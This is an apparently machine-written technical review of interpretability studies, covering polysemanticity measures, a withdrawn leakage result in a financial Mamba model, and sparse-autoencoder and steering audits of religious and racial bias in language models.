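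Raw scores are misleading because a clustering algorithm always finds clusters. Suppose the 50 patches come from 50 different classes and the algorithm splits them into two equal halves. No two patches share a class, so the labels give no evidence for any grouping. Yet Q is 0.30, because knowing a patch's class is enough to identify its half. To correct for this, the researchers build a null distribution by shuffling the cluster assignments 20 times, recalculating Q each time, and recording the mean and standard deviation. In this example, every shuffle also gives 0.30, so the real score is no better than chance.

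They calibrate all three scores against null distributions and multiply the results:

calibrated score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = (raw score − null mean) / null standard deviation

polysemanticity index = calibrated S × calibrated Q × calibrated D

A score at chance level becomes 0.5, so a channel at chance on all three has an index of 0.125. Because the three values are multiplied, failing any one test lowers a channel's index. Z-scores of 2, 2 and 2 give an index of 0.68, while 4, 4 and −1 give 0.26.

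The null for S doesn't work as described. It rotates all 50 vectors together, which preserves the distances between them, and S depends only on those distances. Real and rotated data should therefore get the same score, and every channel should be at chance. Instead, S separated real channels from the null perfectly in the later stage, so the code probably did something other than what the paper describes. The paper also gives two values for how well the full index separates real channels from the null in that stage, 0.599 and 0.987, where 0.5 is chance. The higher value matches the rest of the paper.

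### One step in depth

ResNet-50 has four stages of several layers each, and the study compares the last two, called layer3 and layer4. Scores are higher in layer4. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, gave a p-value far below one in a million. With 2,048 channels in layer4 and 1,024 in layer3, a gap of about 0.10 would be enough to produce such a p-value, so it is a poor guide to the size of the difference. But the layer4 median is above the 75th percentile of layer3, so the gap is at least 0.25, which is substantial.

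It is less clear that the channels in layer4 are more mixed. High-scoring channels in layer3 respond to textures such as fur and stripes, while those in layer4 respond to dog faces, car wheels and bird wings. Class labels and text prompts describe objects better than textures, so Q and D should rise with depth even if mixing stays the same. The index also doesn't measure whether the clusters are unrelated. A dog channel whose top patches form two tight clusters, one of beagles and one of poodles, could do well on all three scores, although the taxonomy would class it as broad rather than mixed.

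To test whether the clusters matter to the channel, the researchers took ten high-scoring channels in layer4 and replaced the patch in an image that activated each channel most. A patch from the same cluster raised the activation by an average of 0.15, relative to the channel's typical range. Pasting that patch elsewhere in the image had almost no effect at the original position. A patch from the channel's other cluster lowered the activation, as did a patch from an unrelated channel. The researchers take this as evidence that the clusters are real, but the drop caused by the other cluster's patch is odd if the channel detects both concepts. Patches from both clusters are among its top 50, so either should activate it strongly. The result suggests that the surrounding image matters, or that one cluster dominates.

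Rankings of individual channels are unstable too. The rank correlation with the standard setting was about 0.42 when the researchers used 40 patches instead of 50, and about 0.21 with 10. When they changed the text model, the correlation between the old and new D scores was only 0.21. The difference between the stages may remain after such changes, but an auditor couldn't rely on the index to pick out particular channels.

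These results support only the claim that, by this index, channels in the last stage of one image classifier split into nameable groups more than those in the stage before it. Two neighbouring stages can't show a trend, and the last stage may be special because it feeds the classification layer.

### The gradient that disappeared

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) reported the opposite trend in a financial model, then withdrew the result. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mambas Selective Gate in Financial Markets*, they trained a six-layer Mamba, a sequence model that carries a running state from step to step instead of using attention. They trained it on about 21 years of daily share prices and economic data to predict returns over the next five days. They then trained an SAE on each layer and checked whether its features responded to one market regime (bull, bear or sideways) or to several.

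They used normalised entropy to measure this. With p_r for the share of a feature's activity that falls in regime r, after correcting for how common each regime is,

normalised entropy = −Σ p_r ln p_r / ln 3

The score is 0 for a feature active in only one regime and 1 for a feature equally active in all three. Roy and colleagues originally called features above 0.70 polysemantic and features below 0.30 monosemantic. They counted 251 polysemantic features at layer 1 and 66 monosemantic ones at layer 5, the last layer, and concluded that mixed features separate into clean ones with depth.

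The current version of the paper attributes this result to the thresholds and to leakage, which means that information about the answer reached the model or the test when it shouldn't have. This happened in two ways. First, the regime labels came from a statistical model of market returns, volatility and interest rates, and the financial model received some of the same variables as inputs. Second, the financial model had an extra output trained to predict the regime. That output read from the end of the model, so training probably pushed the last layer to separate the regimes. Features in that layer that respond to a single regime would then reflect the extra output rather than anything the model learned from predicting prices.

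In the leaky setup, a classifier using SAE features identified the regime with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 1.00. After the researchers removed three overlapping inputs and the extra output, it scored 0.398, compared with 0.435 for a simple classifier on the raw inputs and 0.364 for a classifier using the SAE features of an untrained Mamba. With either source of leakage alone, the score was about 0.37 to 0.40, so the perfect score required both.

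The thresholds could have exaggerated the trend. A feature whose activity is split 72%, 18% and 10% across the regimes has an entropy of 0.706 and counts as polysemantic. At 73%, 17% and 10%, its entropy is 0.693 and it does not. If many features are close to a cutoff, small changes from layer to layer can change the counts a lot. But leakage was probably the main cause, because in the corrected model the counts barely change across layers, even with the old categories. Each layer has between 64 and 68 polysemantic features, and the whole model has one monosemantic feature.

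### Effective rank and participation ratio

Roy and colleagues replaced the counts with measures that have no cutoffs. Two of them describe how many independent directions the features' activations vary along. Both start from the eigenvalues, the variances along the perpendicular axes of the data, and divide each by their total to get shares p_i:

effective rank = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i)

participation ratio = 1 / Σ p_i²

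The participation ratio is the same calculation that gave the equivalent number of equal axes for Li and colleagues' clouds of features. Both measures equal 1 when all the variance is along one axis and the number of axes when it is spread evenly across them. The effective ranks for the two uneven cases below come from *Isotropic Yet Undecodable* (2026), and the other values follow from the formulas.

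| Eigenvalues | Effective rank | Participation ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.2, 0.8 | 1.96 | 1.92 |
| 1.8, 0.2 | 1.38 | 1.22 |
| 2, 0 | 1 | 1 |

*Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) shows that the participation ratio is never larger than the effective rank. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) points out that effective rank is more sensitive to axes with little variance, so the two measures can differ considerably when there are many such axes.

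In the corrected Mamba, the trend is gone by every measure. Effective rank is about 1.9 to 2.0 at all six layers, the participation ratio is about 1.1, and mean normalised entropy stays between 0.94 and 0.97.

The absolute values are less reliable. If a layer has at most 69 live features and its participation ratio rounds to 1.1, its effective rank can't exceed about 1.7, so these formulas can't produce both figures from the same eigenvalues. Perhaps the effective rank uses singular values, the square roots of the eigenvalues, which give small axes more weight. If the researchers didn't first subtract each feature's average activation, the shared average could account for most of the single dominant axis.

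These measures don't directly capture polysemanticity either. Sixty-nine features that each respond to a different set of unrelated things, independently of one another, would have an effective rank near 69, while 69 copies of one clean feature would have an effective rank of 1. A feature that detects only high trading volume would count as polysemantic by its entropy over market regimes if volume were high equally often in all three.

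The SAE settings probably also contribute to the high entropy. Each SAE is designed to keep 32 units active on every input, but only 67 to 69 units per layer are ever active, so the average live unit is active on nearly half of the inputs. Bear markets make up only 12% of the days, so a unit that active can't be specific to them. The model also has no skill at predicting returns on new data, so it may not have learned any market concepts that could become cleaner or more mixed with depth. The corrected study is therefore good evidence against its own earlier claim, but it is only weak evidence about whether concepts become entangled in language models.

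### Controls for any comparison across depth

The original Mamba findings had passed common checks, including tests with random labels and tests on later periods that the model had not trained on. Neither could expose the leakage, because the same overlap between inputs and labels was present in every period. A study that compares layers needs controls aimed at the comparison itself:

- A null at every layer. The DINOv2 study compares SAE features with random vectors over all layers together, which rules out chance for the total but not for the trend. An untrained copy of the model is a stronger null, because it goes through the same analysis. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, used one when they counted neurons that behave alike in separately trained models. The count grew steadily with model size in trained networks but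 not in untrained ones.
- Continuous scores. If a study needs a cutoff, it should report the whole distribution as well and show that the trend holds at other cutoffs, as Liu and Deng did.
- Equal sets of live features. In the first Mamba analysis, layer 1 had 312 live features and layer 4 had 66, so raw counts would have differed even if the layers were equally mixed. The study also counted more selective features than live ones at several layers, which is impossible. Researchers should calculate every measure on the same set of live features and report shares, or draw equal samples from each layer.
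- No leakage. The labels should not come from the model's inputs or from anything it was trained to predict, and the data that selects the features should not also score them. Roy and colleagues had picked features because they responded to bear markets and then found that removing them mattered 14 times as much for bear markets. When they chose features by variance or activity instead, the difference vanished.
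- Evidence that the layer holds the information at all. A linear probe at each layer, like the classifier on DINOv2's class token, would provide it.

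## An audit of religion and violence in five models

Mahran and Simbeck, who trained the small model on nineteenth-century novels, also looked for links between religion and violence in five existing language models, including GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1 8B and two sizes of Gemma 2. In *Mechanistic Interpretability with SAEs* (2026), they count the SAE features that respond both to prompts about a religion and to prompts about terrorism and other violence. They conclude that all five religions they tested are about equally coherent inside the models, but that Islam is linked to violence more often than the others.

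The audit focuses on religion because most research on bias in language models covers gender and race. The paper came out as a preprint in September 2025 and then in the *Proceedings of the 3rd Workshop on Fairness and Bias in AI* (CEUR Workshop Proceedings, 2026).

### From prompts to shared features

Simbeck and Mahran started from lists of keywords:

| Category | Number of keywords | Examples |
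| --- | --- | --- |
| Christianity | 13 | church, gospel, pope, communion |
| Islam | 13 | mosque, hijab, imam, Ramadan |
| Judaism | 12 | synagogue, kosher, rabbi, Hanukkah |
| Buddhism | 13 | monastery, pagoda, monk, stupa |
| Hinduism | 13 | mandir, Diwali, puja, Vedas |
| Violence | 12 | terrorist, extremist, bomb, gun, massacre |

The audit put each keyword into a short sentence, such as "This is a mosque" or "This is the Quran", because keywords alone had given less stable and less interpretable features. It then used Neuronpedia to find the 20 features that each sentence activated most. A feature counts as shared if it appears in the lists for a religion and in the lists for violence.

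In Gemma-2-2b, Islam shares 45 features with violence. Three of the other religions share 37 and the fourth shares 36. To compare religions, Simbeck and Mahran define a Violence Association Index:

index of a religion = 100 × (features it shares with violence) / (average of that number over the five religions)

The average for Gemma-2-2b is (45 + 37 + 37 + 37 + 36) / 5 = 38.4, so the index for Islam is 100 × 45 / 38.4 = 117. In Gemma-2-9b, Islam shares 22 features with violence and each of the other four shares 17, so the average is 18 and the index is 122.

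| Model | Islam shares | The others share | Average | Index for Islam | Index for the others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-2b | 45 | 37, 37, 37, 36 | 38.4 | 117 | 94–96 |
| Gemma-2-9b | 22 | 17, 17, 17, 17 | 18 | 122 | 94 |

The five index values always average 100, so the index shows how a religion compares with the other four. All five religions would score 100 in a model that linked them equally with violence, whether through many features or only a few. The index can also rise while the difference in features falls. Islam shares about eight more features with violence than the other religions do in Gemma-2-2b and only five more in Gemma-2-9b, yet its index is higher in Gemma-2-9b.

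Differences of five or eight features are small when each prompt contributes 20. All eight could come from a single prompt, such as "This is a burka". They could also be one concept counted eight times. Neuronpedia's collections usually have one SAE for each layer, and *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* reports that SAEs trained on nearby layers of the residual stream are highly similar. If one direction linking Islam with terrorism persists through eight layers, a search over the whole collection can return it as eight features. Similarly, the panic feature in GPT-2 small had a counterpart in every layer from 0 to 5.

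### What the sentence template contributes

Every prompt contains the words "This is", so most of the features a prompt activates may have nothing to do with its keyword. The figures for Gemma-2-9b are strong evidence of this. Four of the religions share exactly 17 features with violence, while prompts about the same religion share only 16 or 17 with each other, which is the study's measure of a religion's coherence. If the features were mainly about religion, prompts about Judaism should have much more in common with each other than with prompts about bombs.

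The simplest explanation is that about 17 features respond to the template and appear on nearly every list, which would leave room for only about three per prompt that depend on the keyword. The model also adds a special token at the start of each text, and features that respond to it can be extremely active. Lin (2025), in *New Features, Tools, and Our Podcast*, announces a Neuronpedia search tool that can hide activations on this token, which can "drown out other results", and features that are active on most text, which add noise.

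Simbeck and Mahran expected some background from the template. They argue that because all the sentences have the same form, the background is spread equally over the categories and "can be averaged out during analysis". Subtracting it would work, but the index divides instead. If the template gives each religion the same number of shared features, t, then

index of a religion = 100 × (t + features shared for other reasons) / (t + average of those other features)

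A larger t brings every index closer to 100. The next table shows the index for Islam at different assumed values of t, recalculated from the published overlaps after removing t features from every religion.

| Features assumed to come from the template | Gemma-2-2b | Gemma-2-9b |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 117 | 122 |
| 10 | 123 | 150 |
| 16 | 129 | 300 |
| 30 | 179 | not possible |
| 35 | 294 | not possible |

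An equal background therefore can't explain why Islam scores higher than the others. If anything, the published index understates the difference. But the same data are compatible with an index of 117 or nearly 300, depending on the size of the background, which nobody measured. The difference in features, eight or five, is the same in every row, so it is the figure to test against chance.

The background may not be exactly equal either. Judaism has one prompt fewer than the other religions, and a longer list of prompts gives more chances to match a violence feature. Words for kinds of people may also contribute, since "terrorist", "militant", "radical" and "extremist" all describe a person, as do some of the religious keywords. A feature for "this is a person of some kind" would then connect a religion with violence for a grammatical reason. The lists include more such words for Christianity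 ("christian", "pope", "priest", "pastor") than for Islam ("muslim", "imam"), so this effect should raise Christianity's score and doesn't explain the result for Islam.

The choice of violence keywords could have affected the result. About half of them concern terrorism or extremism, and English-language news reports have used those words about Islamist groups for decades. The list has no "crusade", "pogrom" or "lynching". Scoring the terrorism words separately from general ones such as "gun" and "massacre" would show whether the result holds for violence in general or only for terrorism.

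### Eighteen features and twenty-two

The table for Gemma-2-9b is also inconsistent. It lists 18 unique features for all the religions combined but 22 features shared between Islam and violence. The second number can't be larger than the first, because any feature that Islam shares with violence is also one of the features for all the religions.

The 18 may be an average rather than a count of unique features, because the average of 17, 17, 17, 17 and 22 is exactly 18. The overlaps would then be correct, and the table would only describe one cell wrongly. Alternatively, the code may count some features more than once, for example when the same feature number occurs in the SAEs of two layers, where it refers to two different features. That would affect the overlaps. A list of the features behind each cell, with layer and number, would show which explanation is right.

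### The keyword check

Shared features are weak evidence of an association with violence unless the features themselves concern violence. Simbeck and Mahran therefore counted how often the texts that activate each religion's features contain any of twelve words, such as "terrorism", "crime", "attack" and "shooting". Hinduism scored highest in GPT-2 small and Llama 3.1 8B.

This result fits poorly with the conclusion about Islam. A shared feature that represents violence should have violent words in its activating texts, and six of the twelve words in the check are also violence prompts, so the two measures should agree more often than independent measures would. Some of the disagreement may come from the Hindu keywords. Words like "yajna" and "murti" are rare in English, so a model probably splits them into fragments, and a small SAE is unlikely to have a feature for either. The most active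 features would then be general ones, whose activating texts could be about anything. The words in the check are also ambiguous, since "attack" occurs in chess commentary and "radical" in chemistry.

The researchers used the same method to connect religions with regions of the world, and found that the links largely follow where each religion's followers live. This result is partly built into the word lists. "Mecca" is both a prompt for Islam and a word that counts towards the Middle East, so a feature chosen because it responds to "Mecca" will count as evidence that the model places Islam there. Georgia, Armenia and Azerbaijan count towards both Europe and Asia. If the count also matches parts of words, "oman" will match every "woman". The geographical finding may well be right, since it would be surprising if a model did not connect Islam with the Middle East, but the check would have given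 a similar answer for a model with a much weaker grasp of geography.

### What disappears when layers are pooled

Simbeck and Mahran report one overlap for each religion in each model. They don't break it down by layer, although features shared at layer 0 and at layer 20 are evidence of quite different things.

Neuronpedia labels feature 381 at layer 0 of GPT-2 small as occurrences of the word "terrorists" and related terms, and feature 9022 at layer 9 as ["references to terrorism and related concepts"]. If "This is a mosque" activated the layer 0 feature, the most likely cause would be a fault in the SAE or a coincidence of spelling, because the sentence doesn't contain the word and the model has hardly begun to process it. If it activated the layer 9 feature, the model might really be connecting mosques with terrorism. Either activation would add 1 to the overlap. The labels are only a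 rough guide, so an auditor would have to check both features on real text.

Late features raise a different problem because many of them promote particular next words. After "This is a mosque" and after "This is a bomb", the model probably predicts a full stop, or a word such as "in" or "that". The two prompts will share the features that promote these continuations, whatever the model associates with mosques. In a late layer, the template can therefore create overlap through the predicted next word as well as through the words in the sentence.

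Pooling the layers also lets some of them dominate. By default, Neuronpedia's search ranks the features of an entire collection by their highest activation, though users can restrict it to specific layers or words. Residual-stream vectors usually get longer with depth, by about 4.5% per layer on average according to the online post *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*. The 20 most active features in a pooled search will therefore tend to come from late layers, unless the SAEs rescale their inputs.

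If concepts become more mixed with depth, a search that favours late layers will find more overlap between any two concepts, including religion and gardening. The size of this effect would differ between models because their vectors grow at different rates. An auditor therefore can't use a pooled overlap of 37 in one model and 17 in another to determine which model links religion with violence more.

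### The same audit, one layer at a time

A version of the study that separates the layers needs few changes, and most of them make the comparison simpler. For each layer:

1. Run every prompt and record the features at the keyword only, leaving out "This is a" and the start-of-text token. If the model splits a keyword into fragments, use the last one.
2. For each category, average each feature's activation over the category's prompts and keep the 50 features with the highest averages. Use the same number of prompts for every category.
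3. Count how many of the 50 features for each religion are also among the 50 for violence.
4. Do the same for neutral categories, such as kitchen tools, musical instruments and furniture, in the same sentence template.

The overlap between kitchen tools and violence estimates what the template contributes at that layer, including any features that predict a full stop. Chance would be a much weaker baseline. Two random sets of 50 features from an SAE with 16,384 share 0.15 features on average (50 × 50 / 16,384), so almost any overlap would look significant. Some control categories should also be subjects that often appear in news about violence but aren't targets of prejudice, such as embassies, airports and police stations. If "This is an embassy" shares as many features with violence as "This is a mosque", news coverage is a more likely explanation than prejudice.

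Step 4 could instead remove every feature that is active on most text, and Neuronpedia's newer search tool has a setting for this. But this could also remove broad features that the audit is looking for, such as a general feature for religion. In Lin's demonstration, the tool found a feature for words beginning with "z" only after he relaxed the setting, because a general feature is active on more texts than a specific one.

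The table shows how the audit could turn out in five of the model's 26 layers. All the counts are invented.

| Layer | Islam and violence | Other religions and violence (average) | Neutral categories and violence (average) | Islam minus other religions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 14 | 14 | 13 | 0 |
| 8 | 15 | 11 | 10 | 4 |
| 14 | 18 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| 20 | 19 | 17 | 16 | 2 |
| 25 | 31 | 30 | 30 | 1 |
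| Total | 97 | 82 | 77 | 15 |

Islam overlaps most with violence at layer 25, but so do the other categories, including neutral ones such as kitchen tools. The overlap specific to Islam is at layer 14. The pooled index hides this difference. With 97 shared features for Islam and 82 for each of the other four religions, the average is (97 + 4 × 82) / 5 = 85. This gives Islam an index of 114, close to the real figure for Gemma-2-2b. Neutral categories share 77 features with violence, nearly 80% of Islam's 97.

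A difference of eight features could be due to chance. To check, an auditor can shuffle the religion labels among the study's 64 religious prompts, recalculate the difference at every layer and repeat this a thousand times. With 26 layers and a 5% threshold for each, she should expect one or two layers to pass even if the model treats all religions alike. To avoid this, she can compare the observed differences with the largest difference at any layer in each shuffle. If that largest difference is 6 or less in 95% of the shuffles, only layer 14 passes, and the difference of 4 at layer 8 doesn't count as evidence on its own. Shuffling also guards against a result that depends on one unusual prompt, such as "This is a burka", because the prompt's group changes between shuffles.

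She should report differences, not ratios, because subtracting the neutral overlap can leave a very small denominator. At layer 14, Islam has 10 shared features above the neutral level and the other religions have 2 each, which gives an index of 278. If the other religions each had one feature fewer, the index would be 357. She also shouldn't add up neighbouring layers as though they were independent. If the same eight features appear in layers 13, 14 and 15 under different numbers, they should be counted once.

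This leaves eight features. For each, the auditor can read the texts that activate it, check which words it promotes, and rewrite the prompts without the words that activate it, since early features often respond to a word regardless of its meaning. An average over layers may still miss an association that forms at layer 10 for one keyword and layer 17 for another. Lawson and colleagues found that features often appear at different layers for different tokens, so she should also look at individual prompts before concluding that a layer has no association.

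### Why look inside at all?

An auditor could simply ask a model to finish sentences about Muslims, Christians and Hindus. Simbeck and Mahran argue that audits should also examine the internal representations that shape a model's behaviour, and they see their results as an example of why. They cite a 2021 paper by Abid, Farooqi and Zou on persistent anti-Muslim bias in language models, so it was reasonable to expect a link between Islam and violence inside the models.

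The case for examining a model's internals is strongest when developers have trained it to be polite. Such a model may never say anything hostile about Islam when asked directly, but an internal association between Islam and violence could still affect how it summarises a news story or ranks job applicants. Output tests cover only the situations someone thought to test, while examining the internals might reveal the association before anyone knows which situations it affects.

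A link between Islam and terrorism isn't necessarily a prejudice. A model trained on news learns that some terrorist groups call themselves Islamic, and it needs that information to answer questions about them. Simbeck and Mahran write that models embed both facts and cultural stereotypes. Their overlap measure can't separate the two, partly because prompts such as "This is a mosque" give the model no context in which terrorism would be irrelevant.

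Ordinary sentences about Muslims would be more informative. If the features for terrorism become active on "My neighbour is fasting for Ramadan" but not on "My neighbour is fasting for Lent", the model is activating the concept of terrorism where it is irrelevant. Later layers might still not use those features. An auditor can test this by ablating the features and checking whether the model's continuation changes. A study of race in mortgage decisions used this kind of intervention to check its audit. If the continuation doesn't change, the association makes no difference to what the model writes about the neighbour, though it may matter in other text.

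## An audit of race in mortgage decisions

Simbeck and Mahran counted shared features but didn't test whether those features affect what a model writes. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, a study of race, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) asked Gemma-3-12B-IT, a 48-layer chat model from Google, to approve or deny mortgage applications, then altered its activations to see whether the decisions changed. The paper is a preliminary draft. Both authors work at the Bank of England but write in their own names.

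### Equal approval rates

The researchers created 1,500 pairs of applications. The two applications in a pair have the same credit score, income, loan amount, loan-to-value ratio and county. Only the name differs, and it comes from a list of 15 typically Black or 15 typically White names. The researchers blocked every answer except A (approve) and B (deny). The margin, which is the logit of A minus the logit of B, shows how confident the decision is.

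The model approved 27.27% of applicants with White names and 27.13% of those with Black names. It made different decisions within 22 pairs, favouring the White name in 12 and the Black name in 10. With so few disagreements, the gap is uncertain by only about 0.6 percentage points either way, so the model can't have a large bias on this prompt. The margins were also nearly the same for both groups at each credit score, so the model would pass an audit of its outputs alone.

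### A race vector that grows with depth

To look for race inside the model, Tripathy and Buckmann recorded the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to answer. For each layer:

race vector = average over all pairs of (activations with the Black name − activations with the White name)

Whatever the two applications share cancels out. The vector's length rises from near 0 in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last layer, then drops to about 8 in the last. Tripathy and Buckmann think the model amplifies information about race, then suppresses it just before the output.

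The amplification may be mostly a change of scale. By their figures, the race vector is about 1% as long as the activations at both layer 24 and layer 46, so it seems to grow roughly in step with the residual stream. The final drop may also come from rescaling. They ran the model with Hugging Face's Transformers library, which normally returns the last layer's vectors after a normalisation step. Gemma's vectors are very long by then, so normalisation alone would shrink the difference a lot. The race vector's length relative to the activations, which they also calculate, is the better measure for the last layer.

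A longer race vector also doesn't show that race becomes more entangled with creditworthiness. One could test this by subtracting the average activations of denied applicants from those of approved applicants to get an approval direction, then measuring its cosine with the race vector at each layer. The same calculation for a vector that separates two counties would provide a baseline. Tripathy and Buckmann don't report this comparison.

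### Steering the decision

They tested whether the race vector can change decisions by adding it to the activations at one layer:

steered activations = activations ± intensity × race vector

A plus sign steers towards Black names and a minus sign towards White names. The experiment covered intensities from 5 to 40 at every second layer, using 100 pairs. The model had approved 32 of the applicants with White names and 31 of those with Black names.

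Steering the 32 approved White-named applicants towards Black names at layers 18 to 24 and intensity 40 turned almost all the approvals into denials. Doing the same in early or late layers had little effect. Steering denied applicants in either direction, or approved Black-named applicants towards White names, also changed few decisions. Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that the model's hidden bias is asymmetric.

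But an effect of equal size in both directions could produce the same pattern. Suppose steering towards Black names lowers every margin by 3, steering towards White names raises it by 3, and denials are less close than approvals:

| Applicants | Steered towards | Margin before | Margin after | Decision changes? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White name, approved | Black names | +2 | −1 | yes |
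| Black name, approved | White names | +2 | +5 | no |
| White name, denied | Black names | −6 | −9 | no |
| Black name, denied | White names | −6 | −3 | no |

The model denies nearly three quarters of applications, so it probably denies many by a wide margin. Tripathy and Buckmann already record the margins, and reporting how much steering changes them would show whether the asymmetry is real.

Two other models also gave equal outcomes for both groups and had race vectors that grew with depth. In Qwen2.5-14B, steering worked best on applicants with Black names and in later layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering mostly broke the model, which put less than half of its probability on A and B combined at the layers where steering had an effect.

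### A late vector in a middle layer

Steering Gemma's late layers has little effect, although the race vector is longest there. Tripathy and Buckmann tested whether the late vectors still carry usable information by adding race vectors from layers 40 to 46 at layer 24. The vector from layer 46 flipped all 32 approvals at an intensity of only 10. They conclude that the model keeps a strong racial signal in its late layers but has learned not to use it.

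The experiment suggests that the late vectors still point in a direction that layer 24 can use. It doesn't show that the signal is stronger in those vectors, because the vector from layer 46 is much longer than the one from layer 24, so the same intensity makes a larger change. The late layers may also be insensitive simply because few layers remain to act on the change.

The placebo test has a similar weakness. Tripathy and Buckmann built vectors from pairs of names of the same race, and these were shorter and flipped far fewer decisions. But two groups of White names differ little systematically, so averaging will make that vector short. Tripathy and Buckmann don't mention rescaling the vectors to equal length. A random vector as long as the race vector would be another useful control, since intensity 40 adds a vector about 40% as long as the activations.

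### Sparse autoencoders that found nothing

Tripathy and Buckmann then looked for individual SAE features that represent race. They used Google's published SAEs for this model at layers 12, 24, 31 and 41, each with about 16,000 features. For each feature, they estimated how much its activation depends on the race of the name, controlling for the financial details and the county, and ranked the features by this effect. The top features had nothing recognisable to do with race, although adding the race vector at layer 24 flips decisions.

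They suggest two explanations. Information about race may be spread over many features, or an SAE with 16,000 features may be too narrow to have one for race. The obvious test is to use wider SAEs. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) lists SAEs with 64,000, 256,000 and a million features for these four layers, so the test would not require training new ones. Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it*, the page for a smaller model in the same family, generally recommends the 64,000 or 256,000 width. If a race feature appeared at those widths, it would mean the original SAE was too narrow.

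If none appeared, the question would stay open, because a wider SAE could split race into a separate feature for each name. A better test would use the race vector itself, which divides into a part that the SAE's features rebuild and an error that they miss:

race vector = Σ (change in feature i's average activation × its writing direction) + change in the average error

The researchers could steer with each part separately, at the size it has in the race vector. If the error part flipped decisions, the SAE would be missing the information. If the feature part flipped them, the information would be in the features, and the researchers could add features one by one, largest first, to see how many are needed to flip decisions. Needing only three would point to a problem with labels or rankings, while needing three hundred would mean that the information is spread across many features.

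It is also possible that the SAEs have a race feature that these prompts don't activate at the last token. A name is a weak cue, and a feature might activate on the name but not at the end of the prompt. Adding the words "Black applicant" to some applications and checking feature activations at every token would test this.

### Why an auditor can miss a spread-out association

Suppose race shifts each of 400 features by a tenth of that feature's standard deviation, and the features otherwise vary independently. An auditor who guesses an applicant's race from any one feature will be right about 52% of the time, but if she adds up all 400, she will be right about 84% of the time. She could read every feature's label and find nothing alarming, because no single feature is about race.

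The next layer of the model reads directions in the residual stream rather than individual features, and the sum of 400 small shifts is a direction like any other. An SAE's features are the researcher's way of dividing up the activations, and the model's computation need not follow that division. Removing the features one by one would fail for the same reason as inspecting them one by one, because each accounts for a four-hundredth of the shift.

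For the same reason, counting shared features, as in the religion audit, can miss an association spread across many features. An empty list is therefore evidence against an association held in one or a few features, but provides little evidence about other kinds. Tripathy and Buckmann warn that audits based on SAE features could falsely reassure people.

A clean list would be stronger evidence if the auditor showed that her method can find things that are certainly there. In the mortgage prompts, she could search for features that distinguish one county from another, since the county is written in the application. If the method misses those too, its failure to find race is almost no evidence that race is absent.

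### A feature for Black patients

In *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) found a race feature using clinical text. They studied the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with SAEs of about 16,000 features at layers 12 and 20. They ran hospital discharge summaries through the models, took each feature's highest activation in each summary, and trained a classifier to predict the patient's recorded race from these values. Only 4.3% of the summaries mention race.

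The most predictive feature in both models responds to mentions of African-American ethnicity. Alone, it ranks a random Black patient above a random White one 63% of the time in the smaller model and 72% in the larger. In the summaries, it also responds to cocaine use, imprisonment and gunshot wounds. An auditor inspecting features one by one would find this association if she looked at clinical text. Ahsan and Wallace found that existing labels could be misleading on such text. For example, a feature labelled for vehicle repairs often responded to heart-valve replacements.

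They then amplified the feature while the models judged whether a patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of "Yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. Amplifying a feature for White patients changed the share by −1 and +9 points, respectively. None of the models' explanations gave race as a reason. The prompt required the models to state the patient's race before answering, so some of the effect may have come from that statement in their own output. Repeating the test without that instruction would show how much of the effect it caused.

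In another test, the models wrote short invented case histories, 500 for each condition. The table shows the share that described a Black patient:

| Condition | Model | Before | With an instruction to avoid stereotypes | With the feature ablated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| History of cocaine abuse | Gemma-2-2B | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| Gestational hypertension | Gemma-2-2B | 85% | 71% | 52% |
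| Uterine fibroids | Gemma-2-9B | 99% | 84% | 73% |

Ablation worked better than the instruction in all three cases. Part of the drop could come from replacing the activations with the SAE's imperfect reconstruction. Running the model with the reconstruction but no ablation would test this.

Ahsan and Wallace call this task somewhat contrived and say it offers only weak evidence that SAEs are useful in practice. On more realistic tasks, such as judging a patient's risk from a hospital note or deciding whether to prescribe pain relief, the models' answers depended slightly but significantly on the stated race. Ablating seven race features in the smaller model and nine in the larger left this dependence unchanged in three of five tests and reduced it marginally in the other two. Telling the models not to make assumptions based on race reduced it in four of the five. Ablating the features in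 five layers at once worked no better than ablating them in one.

These findings suggest that race may be fairly localised in simple tasks but spread out and entangled with clinical concepts in complex ones. If so, removing it would also remove medical information. An auditor would also have to check whether each clinical feature was standing in for race, which is what she wanted the SAE to do.

### Neurons for race in the last layers

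In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) looked for race-related neurons without using SAEs. They trained a probe on the final layer of Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to recognise which racial or ethnic group a text refers to. They then searched the last four MLP layers for neurons that write in the probe's directions, and kept those for which the words they promote most fit the group.

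They found many such neurons, each covering a different part of the idea. Some promote group names, and others promote countries, surnames or words about colonialism. One neuron in Qwen, found with a probe for Black patients, promotes "racism", "Harlem" and "segregation". The probes also gave different results for clinical sentences that name a race and those that only hint at it, for example by mentioning an interpreter.

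To test what the neurons do, Hu and colleagues asked the models to infer a patient's race from such hints. Llama misclassified 395 of 537 White patients as Asian. The researchers then took the misclassified sentences and set the neurons behind the favoured wrong answer to strongly negative values. Using neurons from the probes for explicit mentions raised the share of correct answers from zero to 100% in Qwen, 75% in Mistral and about 80% in Llama. Neurons from the probes for hints had less effect, even in Llama, where they were the more active group, so a neuron's activity is a poor guide to its effect on the answer.

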